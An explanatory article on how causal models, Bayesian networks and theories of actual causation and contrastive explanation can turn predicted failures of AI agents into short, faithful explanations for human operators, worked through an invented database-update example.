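# Explaining Failure Predictions from Causal Models to the Operators of AI Systems

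## Causal models, failure predictions and the people who act on them

A causal model is a mathematical description of what depends on what in a system, and so of what would happen if someone changed part of it. Engineers build causal models for robots and for AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, using tools as they go). They use the models to estimate how likely a task is to fail and which change would make failure less likely. Both estimates matter most to the operator, the person who supervises the system in use and can stop it, correct it or change the conditions it works under. A failure here is a task or output that goes wrong by the standards of the people who asked for it, and a failure prediction is the probability, estimated beforehand, that this will happen.

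Operators have seldom built the causal model themselves and often have little time, so they need an explanation much shorter than the model. Reducing dozens of variables to two sentences means omitting information, and it is difficult to omit only what the operator doesn't need.

### Why operators need causes as well as probabilities

Much current work on predicting the failures of AI agents uses no causal model. A predictor reads the record of a run and gives it a score. Researchers usually grade predictors by AUROC, which is the share of all pairs of one failed and one successful run in which the failed run has the higher score. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a system by Cho and colleagues that reached 0.941 on a set of telecom tasks and 0.799 for a coding agent. Those figures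 come from complete runs, when an operator can no longer prevent anything. Predictions made during a run can still save money. The same paper describes a system by Wang and colleagues that restarts unpromising runs and cuts the text that agents process by 14.6 to 20.4%, with false alarms on 5% of the runs that would have succeeded.

A failure score doesn't show why a run is in trouble, and the right response depends on the reason. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) distinguishes three reasons a coding agent can fail. If the issue is too hard for almost any model, the operator should stop the run or bring in a person. If the model is too weak, a stronger one should take over. If this one attempt went badly, the same model could well succeed on a second try. Shi and Assunção trained predictors on runs by seven models on a benchmark of 500 software issues. They compared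 these predictors with a score that ignores the run and counts only how many of 16 other models failed on the same issue. That score reached an AUROC of 0.92. The predictors reached 0.62 to 0.63 and added nothing measurable to knowing which issue and which model were involved. The findings are preliminary and come mainly from one benchmark and fairly simple predictors, but they show how an alarm can correctly predict a failure without helping the operator choose between a retry and a stop.

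Acting on an accurate prediction can do harm. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict agents' failures, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When the predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the model interrupted the agent by either undoing its last action or adding a warning to what it read. On a question-answering benchmark, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%.

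Let p be the share of tasks that fail without interruption, r the share of those that interruption rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful tasks that it ruins. Interruption changes the success rate by pr − (1 − p)d, so it raises the rate only when p exceeds d/(r + d). In a pilot in a simulated household, r was estimated at about 12% and d at about 56%, which gives a threshold of 82%. The agent failed at 89% of the tasks there, and interruption helped a little. To decide whether to interrupt, an operator needs estimates of r and d as well as p.

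### An invented example

The following case is invented, and so are its numbers. An AI agent updates a company's databases. Sometimes its copy of the schema, the description of which tables and columns a database contains, is stale. Call this S; it has probability 0.2. Half of the tasks are long (C, probability 0.5), and the length of a task has nothing to do with the state of the schema. Both conditions make failure (F) more likely:

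| Probability of failure | Long task | Short task |
|---|---|---|
| Stale schema | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Current schema | 0.2 | 0.05 |

A stale schema also tends to cause a warning in the log (W). The warning appears with probability 0.8 when the schema is stale and 0.1 when it is current. The warning does not affect the task.

A causal graph is the drawing of such a model, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Here the arrows run from S to F, from C to F and from S to W. The missing arrows are claims too: by leaving out an arrow from W to F, the engineer asserts that the warning does not itself cause failures. Adding the probabilities turns the drawing into a Bayesian network, which is a graph without cycles plus, for each variable, a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. The probability of any complete state of affairs is then a product of table entries:

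P(S, C, W, F) = P(S) × P(C) × P(W | S) × P(F | S, C)

Eight numbers fill the tables. Without the graph, four yes-or-no variables would need fifteen.

### Seeing and intervening

*Causal Reasoning*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of a house with its lights on. Someone who sees the lights on infers that somebody is home, but someone who switches them on can't infer that from the lights. The same distinction between observing and intervening applies to the database agent's warning.

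Suppose the operator sees the warning. Runs with a stale schema and a warning make up 16% of all runs (0.2 × 0.8), and runs with a current schema and a false warning make up 8% (0.8 × 0.1). The schema is therefore stale in two out of three runs with a warning. Averaged over long and short tasks, a run fails with probability 0.7 if the schema is stale and 0.125 if it is current. The chance of failure given the warning is therefore 2/3 × 0.7 + 1/3 × 0.125, or about 51%. Without the warning, the same calculation gives about 16%.

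Switching off the warning would leave the overall chance of failure at 24% and deprive the operator of a useful sign, though an operator who knew only those two percentages might conclude that the warning should be removed. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, whatever its usual causes would have made it. The usual notation marks an intervention with the word "do". P(F | W = 1) is about 0.51, while P(F | do(W = 0)) and P(F | do(W = 1)) are both 0.24. In the graph, an intervention on W removes the arrow that leads into W and leaves every other arrow in place. This structure has long been known in philosophy, where the standard example is a barometer that drops before a storm because low air pressure causes both (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Probabilistic Causation*).

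Other interventions do help, and which one helps most depends on what the operator has seen:

| Chance of failure | Do nothing | Silence the warning | Refresh the schema | Split a long task into short ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log not checked | 24% | 24% | 12.5% | 14% |
| Warning seen | 51% | 51% | 12.5% | 35% |
| Warning absent | 16% | 16% | 12.5% | 7% |

If the warning is in the log, refreshing the schema is a much better remedy than shortening the task. If it isn't, the schema is probably already current, and shortening the task helps more. A good explanation has to tell the operator that the warning helps show which remedy to choose, but that suppressing it would not prevent failures.

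Observational data can also rank remedies in the wrong order. *Explainable and Interpretable Decision-Making for Robotic Tasks* (Diehl, 2022), a thesis on robot failures, illustrates this with a well-known data set of 700 patients with kidney stones. The recovery rate was 78% after open surgery and 83% after a less invasive treatment. But doctors had used surgery mostly on large stones, which are harder to cure. If each treatment had gone to the same mix of patients, surgery would have had the higher recovery rate, 83% to 78%. This correction requires the size of the stones, and without it, data from any number of further patients would not have settled which treatment was better.

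### Counterfactuals, and what each model can answer

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Association concerns what seeing one thing suggests about another. Intervention concerns what would happen if someone took an action. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in the same case had something been different. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but the reverse is not true.

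A Bayesian network may not contain enough information to answer a counterfactual question exactly. Suppose the database agent failed a long task with a stale schema, and we want to know whether a current schema would have prevented the failure. Out of 100 long tasks, 90 fail with a stale schema and 20 fail with a current one, but the network's probability tables do not show how many would fail in both cases. That number must be between 10 and 20, so a current schema would have prevented between 70 and 80 of the 90 failures. The probability that it would have prevented this one is therefore between 78 and 89%, and the network cannot narrow that range. The range can be much wider. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), a worker breathes asbestos and develops lung cancer, and similar figures show only that the probability he would have stayed healthy without the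 asbestos is between 45 and 100%.

A structural causal model can answer counterfactual questions. It replaces each probability table with an equation that sets a variable's value from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model, and it assigns probabilities to those factors. To answer a counterfactual question about a run, one updates these probabilities using what happened in the run, makes the imagined change, and recalculates. "It failed because the schema was stale" sounds to most people like a counterfactual claim, but many of the models behind such explanations support only claims about interventions.

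A Bayesian network is a causal model, and can predict the effects of interventions, only if its arrows stand for causes. Records of past runs may be unable to show whether they do. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) places Bayesian networks at the level of association, while *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) places the networks that Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro use to explain robot failures at the level of intervention. These placements are compatible, because a network's level depends on what its arrows mean. In the database example, if one arrow is reversed so that it runs from the warning to the stale schema, and the tables are adjusted to match, the new network fits every possible record of past runs exactly as well as the old one. Read as a causal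 model, though, the new network implies that silencing the warning would cut failures from 24% to 16%, which is false.

### What the model describes

The variables in both the database example and Diehl's models belong to the task and its surroundings. Diehl's models connect, for instance, how far off-centre a robot places a cube with whether the tower stays up. An operator can often act on causes like these without knowing anything about how the machine works inside.

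Other causal models describe the effects of an agent's own actions, and their variables are the steps of a run. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) changes one step of a failed run, lets the agent continue, and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. According to Shah, the step that carries out the harm, such as issuing a refund the agent should not have issued, is usually not the step at which the agent decided on it. *CausalFlow* (2026) also changes steps and re-runs what follows, to find the smallest repair that works. It turned a substantial share of failed runs into successful ones on four benchmarks.

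A causal model may also describe the internal workings of the AI model. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) begins with moments at which a supervisor had to correct an agent, as when the agent asked which draft the user meant although the context had already settled it, and traces the mistake to computations inside the language model. (In the experiments a rule-based program stood in for the supervisor, and the researchers checked its verdicts against those of human annotators.)

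A single failed update could have three kinds of correct explanation: the schema was stale, the agent skipped the step of checking it, and some pattern of activity in the network led the agent to skip that step. Only the first is clearly something the operator can act on. The last is mainly useful to a developer. A good explanation of the agent's surroundings does not explain how the AI model reasons.

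### Faithfulness, model accuracy and clarity

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Model accuracy is how well the model matches the world, and clarity is how easily and correctly the intended reader understands the explanation. People often use the word "good" for all three. The sentence "silencing the warning will reduce failures" is clear but unfaithful to the database model. It is faithful to the network with the reversed arrow, but just as misleading, because that model is wrong about the world. A printout of all eight probabilities would be faithful, and accurate if the model is, but most operators could do little with it.

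The US standards institute NIST makes much the same distinctions in different terms. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), "explanation accuracy" corresponds to faithfulness, "decision accuracy" is whether the system's output is correct, and an explanation is "meaningful" if its intended recipient understands it. Phillips and colleagues add that detail and accessibility can conflict, because a full account may be hard for its audience to understand and a brief one may fail to characterise the system.

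An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a system whose highlights are meant to show the words behind its answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

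There is some evidence that more plausible explanations also tend to be more faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found this correlation using activation patching to measure faithfulness, which means copying internal activity from one run of a language model into another to see what changes. But another language model judged the plausibility, and the paper urges caution because its sample was small. A correlation like this does not justify measuring one property and reporting the other.

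### Where an explanation can go wrong

Between the world and the operator's decision lie three steps, and an explanation can fail at any of them.

A causal model misrepresents the world when it omits a common cause, has an arrow pointing the wrong way or contains wrong probabilities. Formal theory can show which of these faults the available data could never reveal. Any further evidence has to come from the system itself. Investigators can compare predictions with outcomes, run the same task repeatedly or, best of all, intervene, for example by refreshing the schema on a random half of the runs and counting failures. Tests on artificial cases help less than they seem to. Shah's method recovered the decisive step in synthetic models where he had planted it. This is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it does not show how often they hold for real agents.

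The step from model to message fails when the explanation drops or distorts something in the model, such as when a message mentions the warning but omits the schema. Checking this step does not require users. Formal theory can help here too, by establishing what a shorter account must preserve, and engineering tests can compare the message with the model's calculations. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and rule out human judgement here altogether, arguing that people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

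An accurate message fails if the operator misunderstands it or learns nothing from it. For example, an operator may read the true statement "failure is likely when the warning appears" as advice to silence the warning. Researchers can detect such failures only by studying people. Controlled experiments can show whether readers pick the right remedy, and whether they act on correct predictions and disregard wrong ones. Workplace observation and interviews can show whether operators read the message at all when other alarms are sounding, and whether they have the authority to take the recommended action. Staff may also know of a cause that the model's builders left out, so workplace studies sometimes help to check the model too.

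## Theory: which causes belong in an explanation

In the database example, the operator can learn something about a coming failure from three facts: the schema is stale, the task is long, and the log contains a warning. A message of one or two sentences has room for perhaps one of them. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed several ways to choose, but most of their theories deal with events that have already happened and need some adjustment to fit predictions.

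### What counts as a cause of one event

An actual cause is the cause of a particular event, as in "the stale schema made this run fail", as opposed to a general claim such as "stale schemas cause failures". Lawyers test for actual causes by asking whether the effect would have occurred but for the supposed cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a well-known example to show that this test can miss a cause. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so her throw fails the test even though we still want to call it the cause.

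Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by applying it while holding some other facts in place. In Halpern's 2015 version, a setting X = x is an actual cause of an event if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the event both happened.
2. For some set of other variables (possibly empty), if those variables had kept the values they actually had and X had been different, the event would not have happened.
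3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

In the bottle example, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. The bottle would then have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because it makes no difference to the bottle whichever facts we hold fixed. The third condition excludes unnecessary parts from a cause. For example, if someone starts a fire by dropping a lit cigarette and also sneezes, the sneeze is not part of the cause.

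Earlier versions also let the other variables take values they did not actually have, which changes the result when either of two causes would have been enough. If lightning and an arsonist's match could each have burned down the forest alone, the earlier versions count each as a cause, while the 2015 version counts only the two together. Suppose a run that was long and used a stale schema failed, and either condition alone would have made it fail. The earlier versions count the stale schema as a cause, even though refreshing it would not have prevented the failure. Under the 2015 version, the explanation has to name both conditions. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that his version is right, and thinks the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

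The choice of definition also matters for fault trees, the diagrams safety engineers use to break a system failure down into combinations of component failures. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) discusses a lock in Utrecht where members of the public watch an underwater camera and ring an online doorbell when fish are waiting. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if the public and the lock's operator both fail to act. If the power is out and nobody rings, but the operator is at his post, the original definition gives different answers for two logically equivalent models. The public's failure to ring is a cause of the lock staying shut if the model connects the three basic failures directly to the lock, but not if the engineer adds a variable for "the alert fails". Under the 2015 version, it is not a cause in either model. Caltais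 and colleagues regard the original definition's sensitivity as an advantage, because an intermediate part might fail for some reason the engineer has missed. However, an operator who reads only the message can't tell which model it came from.

### What the listener already knows

Naming a cause of an event doesn't always explain the event. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, define an explanation relative to the situations that the listener thinks possible. The event must have happened in all of them. The explanation must be enough to establish a cause of the event in each situation where the explanation is true, and it must contain nothing superfluous. The listener must also not already know whether the explanation is true.

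Because of the last requirement, an explanation that helps one person can be useless to another. Halpern and Pearl borrow the example of a Mr Johansson, who worked for years in asbestos manufacturing and has lung cancer. Someone who already knows where he worked needs to be told that asbestos causes lung cancer, while someone who knows the risks of asbestos needs to be told about his job. Similarly, an operator who has just found a stale schema needs to learn that stale schemas make long tasks fail. A colleague who learned that last month only needs to be told that the schema is stale.

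Few explanations hold in every situation the listener thinks possible, so Halpern and Pearl grade partial ones. Victoria is tanned, and someone suggests that she went to the Canary Islands. That explains the tan only if it was sunny there. If the probability that it was sunny is 0.9, given that she went and came back tanned, the suggestion is a partial explanation with a "goodness" of 0.9. Halpern and Pearl allow other definitions of cause to be used in their definition of explanation. With the 2015 version, "the schema was stale" as an explanation of a failed long run has a goodness of between 0.78 and 0.89, the range calculated earlier for the chance that a current schema would have prevented the failure.

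A second grade, explanatory power, measures how likely the explanation was to bring the event about, judged from what the listener believed beforehand. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors had measured it by how probable the explanation makes the event, so a falling barometer would explain rain very well. Halpern and Pearl count only the situations in which the explanation is an actual cause, so the barometer and the log warning both score zero. An explanation with more power is usually more detailed, and so less likely to be true. Halpern and Pearl give no rule for weighing power against probability.

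### Explaining a network without asking about causes

Halpern and Pearl were arguing against the dominant approach in AI at the time, in which a program explained an observation by searching a Bayesian network for the most probable state of the world given the evidence. Chajewska and Halpern (1997) objected in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* that such explanations depend heavily on which variables the model contains and are often much longer than necessary.

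The database network shows the first problem. Suppose we know only that a run failed. If we leave the warning out of the model, the most probable state is a stale schema with a long task, at 37.5%, followed by a current schema with a long task, at 33%. With the warning included, two states tie for most probable at 30%. One is a stale schema, a long task and a warning, and the other is a current schema, a long task and no warning. Adding a variable that has no effect on failure therefore creates a tie, and one of the tied "explanations" includes a current schema, which makes failure less likely.

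More recent tools often rank a model's inputs by how strongly they correlate with the output. In the database example, failure has a probability of 70% given a stale schema, 51% given a warning and 34% given a long task. This ranking puts the warning above the long task, although the warning causes no failures. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) warns that explanations based purely on correlations can hinder decisions, and gives the predicted failure of a production facility as an example.

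Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining The Behavior Of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms With Causal Learning*, tried to separate the two kinds of input automatically. They generated 5,000 images in which vertical bars and circles made a certain response more likely. Rectangles had no effect but tended to appear alongside circles. After training a neural network to predict the response, they ran a causal search on its predictions, leaving circles out of the list of candidate causes. The search correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause and rectangles as merely associated with the predictions. The test was favourable because they had built the right answer into the images, but omitting circles was realistic.

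### A failure that has not happened yet

A predicted failure can't satisfy Halpern and Pearl's definitions as they stand, because both require that the event has occurred. Beckers (2022) points out in *Causal Explanations and XAI* that although prediction naturally concerns the future and explanation the past, people want explanations of past events so that they can decide what to do next. An operator needs to know how changing something now would affect the probability of failure.

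This question is about an intervention and is easier to answer than the question about the past. For a long run that has not started, the database network gives an exact figure of 20% for the risk after a schema refresh, whereas it could give only a range for a long run that had already failed. So a forward-looking explanation can be more precise than a post-mortem based on the same model.

An accurate explanation can still mislead. In Beckers's example, a bank grants a loan if the applicant's income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. One applicant earns 75,000, has 25,000 in savings and is refused. With the same savings, they would need an income above 100,000. In this example savings also rise with income, so an income above 85,000 would be enough. But if the bank tells them this, they may find a better-paid job, spend the savings and be refused again.

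Beckers concludes that an explanation should also list the variables that must be left alone. For the database agent, the 20% holds only if nobody changes the structure of the database between the refresh and the end of the run. This condition is usually not worth mentioning, but it is when a colleague is moving tables.

Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of a deterministic model, in which the right action can guarantee the outcome. In the database model, no action guarantees success, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

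### The shortest contrastive explanation

Miller (2018) reports in *Contrastive Explanation* that an especially important finding from his survey of more than 250 papers in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science is that people who ask why something happened usually mean "why this rather than that?", even if they leave the second half unsaid. A good answer to why a picture shows a crow rather than a magpie mentions the magpie's white colouring and leaves out the beak and feathers, which both birds have. Miller builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's "difference condition", under which the answer should cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the alternative. The explainer therefore needs to know only the causes that differ.

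Suppose the company accepts a failure risk below 0.3, and the operator has confirmed before the run starts that the schema is stale and the task is long. The question is why this run has a risk of 0.9 rather than one below 0.3.

| Change made now | Risk of failure | Below 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | No |
| Hide the warning | 0.9 | No |
| Shorten the task | 0.5 | No |
| Refresh the schema | 0.2 | Yes |
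| Refresh the schema and shorten the task | 0.05 | Yes |

Of the three single changes, only refreshing the schema is enough. Every larger combination that works includes it, so it is the only minimal answer. The explanation is therefore "This run will probably fail because the schema is stale. Refreshing it lowers the risk from 90% to 20%." *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) represents such an explanation as a pair of settings of the same variables, one actual and one alternative, which must differ in every variable. Here the pair is "stale" and "current". Task length is the same in both cases, so the explanation omits it.

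That omission hides the fact that the long task is also a cause of the high risk. Shortening it after the refresh would lower the risk from 20% to 5%. The message also omits the 30% limit, which helped determine the explanation. With a limit of 10%, refreshing would not be enough, and the explanation would have to name both conditions. With a limit of 60%, either change would be enough, so there would be two equally short explanations. The operator could then choose the easier remedy, but only if the message gave both.

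The causal model does not determine a single figure for how much each cause contributes, because the figure depends on which cause is fixed first. Fixing both the schema and the task removes 85 percentage points of risk. If the schema is fixed first, it accounts for 70 of those points and the task for 15. If the task is fixed first, it accounts for 40 and the schema for 45.

The message also depends on the operator having checked the schema. If they have only seen the warning, the risk for a long task is 67% and there is a one-in-three chance that the schema is current. Refreshing the schema is still the only single change that brings the risk below the limit, since shortening the task only lowers it to 35%. The advice is therefore still correct, but "because the schema is stale" should become "probably because the schema is stale".

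A badly chosen comparison can also lead to bad advice. Miller distinguishes questions about an imagined alternative from questions about another case that occurred, such as "why is this run in danger when yesterday's was fine?" Suppose yesterday's run was short, had a stale schema and happened to succeed. The two runs differ only in length, so a correct contrastive answer cites length as the cause. But shortening the task still leaves a 50% risk, the same risk yesterday's run faced. For a prediction, it is safer to compare the run with an acceptable level of risk than with whichever earlier run comes to mind.

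### The causes people find natural

People also favour abnormal causes. Miller describes an example by the philosopher Germund Hesslow, in which a barn burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The oxygen, the dry hay and the lack of sprinklers were also necessary, but most people accept the cigarette as the explanation because most barns meet the other three conditions without catching fire.

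Formal definitions have had to account for this habit. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern concluded that equations alone could not match people's judgements and added a theory of what is normal. In one difficult case, which Halpern discusses again in 2015, a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. Most people deny that the antidote saved the drinker. The earlier versions of the definition imply that it did, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. The theory of normality excludes that possibility as too far-fetched. Operators meet the same situation whenever they refresh a schema that was already current and the run succeeds.

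In the database example, the abnormal cause is also the one worth acting on, but this is a coincidence of the numbers. A stale schema stands out because only 20% of runs have one, while half of all tasks are long. If the company hardly ever refreshed its copies, so that 95% of runs started with a stale schema, and long tasks were rare, the long task would be the unusual feature, and most people would presumably name it as the cause. Refreshing the schema would still lower the risk to 0.2, and shortening the task would still leave it at 0.5. Whether a condition is worth changing depends on what happens when someone changes it, not on how often it occurs, which is what makes it normal or abnormal. For the owner of the barn, too, the absence of sprinklers may be the most useful cause to hear about, because his other barns normally lack them as well.

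The preference for few causes is better justified as a guide to action. Miller cites arguments that contrastive explanations are easier to give and to receive, and Halpern and Pearl's definitions exclude superfluous parts for separate reasons. Naming one cause is enough as long as one change brings the risk within the limit. When the limit is 0.1, an operator who stops after the first plausible cause will refresh the schema and start a run with twice the risk the company allows.

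None of these preferences guarantees that the operator can do anything about the cause. If only the database team can refresh the schema and they have gone home, the best available advice may be to postpone the run. Halpern and Pearl mention a version of their definition in which only certain settings of the variables are allowable. They introduced it to deal with awkward examples, but it could also be used to restrict the settings to changes this operator can make. Beckers adds that some changes are possible but hard to make, and that explanations could be scored accordingly. A sensible order is to find the changes that bring the risk below the limit, discard the ones the operator can't make, and use people's preferences only to choose among the rest and word them.

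### The cost of exact answers

A person can check every combination of three variables, but this is often impossible in large models. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern, 2014) reviews the known results. Under the original definition, deciding whether something is an actual cause is NP-complete even when every variable is yes-or-no, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the model. The problem is harder still when variables take more values, and the paper shows that the updated definition made it harder again. Halpern gives lower complexity as one of the advantages of his 2015 version.

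Restricting the model can make explanations easier to compute. Caltais and colleagues find that causes are easier to compute in fault trees under two of the three definitions, largely because an extra failure in a fault tree can never repair the system. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) uses models in which no input affects another, which lets a program check a single-variable explanation in polynomial time, not counting the time the classifier itself needs. But Beckers proves that under this assumption, several quite different notions of sufficient explanation, counterfactual explanation and cause become indistinguishable. The assumption would also remove the arrow from the stale schema to the warning in the database model, so the model could no longer show why the warning is a symptom.

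Searching only for short explanations also saves time. Forty yes-or-no conditions can be changed in about a trillion combinations, but only 820 of these involve one or two changes. A program can test all 820 if it can calculate each probability quickly from the network. If avoiding the failure takes three changes at once, this search will find nothing. The message should then say that no single change or pair of changes is enough, which is a weaker claim than saying the failure is unavoidable.

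### The questions an operator must be able to answer

Marfil and colleagues collect the questions people ask robots: what are you going to do, how, why, and why this instead of that? Chockler's *Causes and Explanations in Practical Applications* lists questions from laypeople, experts and developers, from "can I trust you?" to "how can I correct an error?" An operator facing a predicted failure needs five answers, and the database model can't supply all of them.

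| Question | Answer in the database example | What the model must contain |
|---|---|---|
| What will fail? | This update of the company's database | A definition of failure that people can check |
| When? | None | Times, or the steps of the run |
| Why? | The schema is stale and the task is long | Arrows that stand for causes |
| What would prevent it? | Refreshing the schema, which lowers the risk to 20% | The effects of the changes this operator can make |
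| How sure is the model? | None | The amount of evidence behind each probability |

The missing time matters because the operator has to apply a remedy early enough for it to work. Refreshing the schema helps before the agent writes to the database, but may be useless a minute later.

The last question is how far an estimate can be trusted, which is easy to confuse with the first number in the message. That number, a risk of 90%, is the model's estimate of how likely failure is. Suppose the estimate of 20% for long tasks with a current schema came from ten past runs, two of which failed. A standard 95% confidence interval would then run from about 6 to 51%, and the operator couldn't tell whether refreshing the schema would bring the risk below the company's limit of 30%. If the estimate came from a thousand runs with 200 failures, the interval would be 18 to 23%, and the operator could be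 fairly confident that refreshing the schema would bring the risk below the limit, as long as the new run resembles the old ones.

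## Theory: how far an explanation can be simplified

The message "This run will probably fail because the schema is stale" leaves out the length of the task, although long tasks fail more often. Whether the message is faithful to the model depends on how one measures faithfulness. The omission may or may not do harm, depending on what the operator will use the message for.

### Measures of faithfulness

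The most direct way to test an explanation is to change the factor it cites and see whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a version for text, called erasure, in which researchers delete words from the input. Deleting words marked as important in the explanation should change the model's decision, while deleting words marked as unimportant should not. In the database example, "the schema is stale" passes a test of this kind because refreshing the schema lowers the estimated risk of a long task from 0.9 to 0.2. "There is a warning in the log" fails because silencing the warning doesn't change the estimate.

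Other measures compare cases without changing them. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) define two in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*. Consistency is the probability that another case with the same explanation gets the same prediction. Sufficiency is the probability that another case gets the same prediction if the explanation is true of it, even if the system explained that case differently. Suppose a program labels a photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra. Consistency covers only the other photographs whose labels the program explained by a zebra, while sufficiency covers every other photograph containing a zebra, including any whose label the program explained by a baobab tree.

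An explanation can have high consistency but low sufficiency, as the database example shows. Suppose a program raises an alarm when the risk exceeds 0.6, which happens only if the schema is stale and the task is long. If the program explains every alarm with "the schema is stale", the consistency of that explanation is 1, because every run that receives it is an alarm. Its sufficiency is only 0.5, because half of the runs with a stale schema are short and cause no alarm. Consistency alone is easy to achieve, since a program that explained every alarm with "code A" and every other run with "code B" would also have a consistency of 1. Sufficiency rules out such codes because it requires that someone can tell from the case, without seeing the prediction, whether the explanation applies.

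Both measures also depend on how often each kind of case comes up. If 90% of the company's tasks were long, the sufficiency of "the schema is stale" would rise from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the model and the message stayed the same. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials, which might be reasonable in North America but not in Australia. They advise checking an explanation method's faithfulness on the population it will serve before using it.

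They also found that a complete explanation can be impossible to check in this way. They trained a simple model to classify film reviews and compared several ways of highlighting words to explain its decisions. Highlighting the word with the largest weight in the model had an estimated sufficiency of 0.71, compared with 0.48 for always highlighting the first word. Highlighting the whole review should score 1 by definition, but the estimate was 0 because no two reviews had the same explanation, which left nothing to compare.

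Simulatability is how well someone who has the explanation can predict what the system will do in related cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much the explanation improves those predictions. An observer sees one case and the system's answer, then predicts the system's answer to a slightly different case, once without the explanation and once with it:

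score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 30% of the errors and score 0.3. A negative score means the explanations mislead the observer. The score depends heavily on the choice of related cases. Mayne and colleagues cite a test in which a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the observer must then predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. That answer depends mostly on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation didn't cover. To avoid this problem, Mayne and colleagues mainly used real cases that differed in at most two features.

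The observers were language models, so a high score shows that the text contains useful information, but an operator might still miss it. With human observers, the score would depend on both the faithfulness and the clarity of the explanation, because a person can predict wrongly if the explanation is false or if they misread it.

### Leaving something out and saying something false

The explanation "Refreshing the schema will lower the risk" omits the length of the task but is true for tasks of any length. It would be false to add that the length makes no difference. A false explanation can still be very easy to read. *Explainability in Process Outcome Prediction* (Stevens and De Smedt, 2022) gives an invented explanation for a weather forecast as an example: if the grass is green, it will rain.

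The distinction is harder to draw for numbers. Across long and short tasks together, 70% of runs with a stale schema fail. An operator who reads "the risk is 70%" beside a short task will think it describes that run, for which the model's estimate is 50%. "Runs with a stale schema fail 70% of the time" is true, and leaves the operator to ask whether this run is typical.

Omitting a variable can also make the remaining causal claims false. Suppose the engineer shortens the model by dropping the schema, which is a common cause of the warning and the failure. Warnings and failures still occur together in the records. If the engineer draws an arrow from the warning to failure, the model still predicts failures correctly from the warning, but like the network with the reversed arrow, it wrongly implies that silencing the warning would prevent some of them. If the engineer leaves the arrow out,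 the model correctly implies that silencing the warning would not prevent any failures, but it can no longer use the warning to predict them. The length of the task affects only failure, so the engineer can drop it without making the other arrows wrong.

### Exact abstraction

Causal abstraction makes this precise by defining when a simple causal model gives the same answers as a detailed one. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, start from a definition that Rubenstein and colleagues published in 2017, and illustrate it with an election. In the detailed model, 99 people vote on a proposal, and the campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The simple model replaces the voters with three groups of 33 and records only each group's total and which side won. To compare the models, one proceeds as follows:

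1. Choose an intervention in the detailed model, such as running the first advertisement.
2. Calculate its effect on all 99 votes, then add up the votes by group.
3. Make the matching intervention in the simple model and calculate its effect on the groups directly.
4. Check that both routes lead to the same probabilities, and repeat for every allowed intervention.

If the results always match, the simple model is an exact transformation of the detailed one. Let L be the detailed model and H the simple one, τ the rule that turns detailed states into simple ones, and ω the rule that finds the matching intervention. The condition is then

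τ(P_L after i) = P_H after ω(i), for every allowed intervention i

The simplification works here because the members of each group respond to the advertisements in the same way and nobody intervenes on individual voters. Forcing the third voter to vote yes has no clear counterpart in a model that contains only groups.

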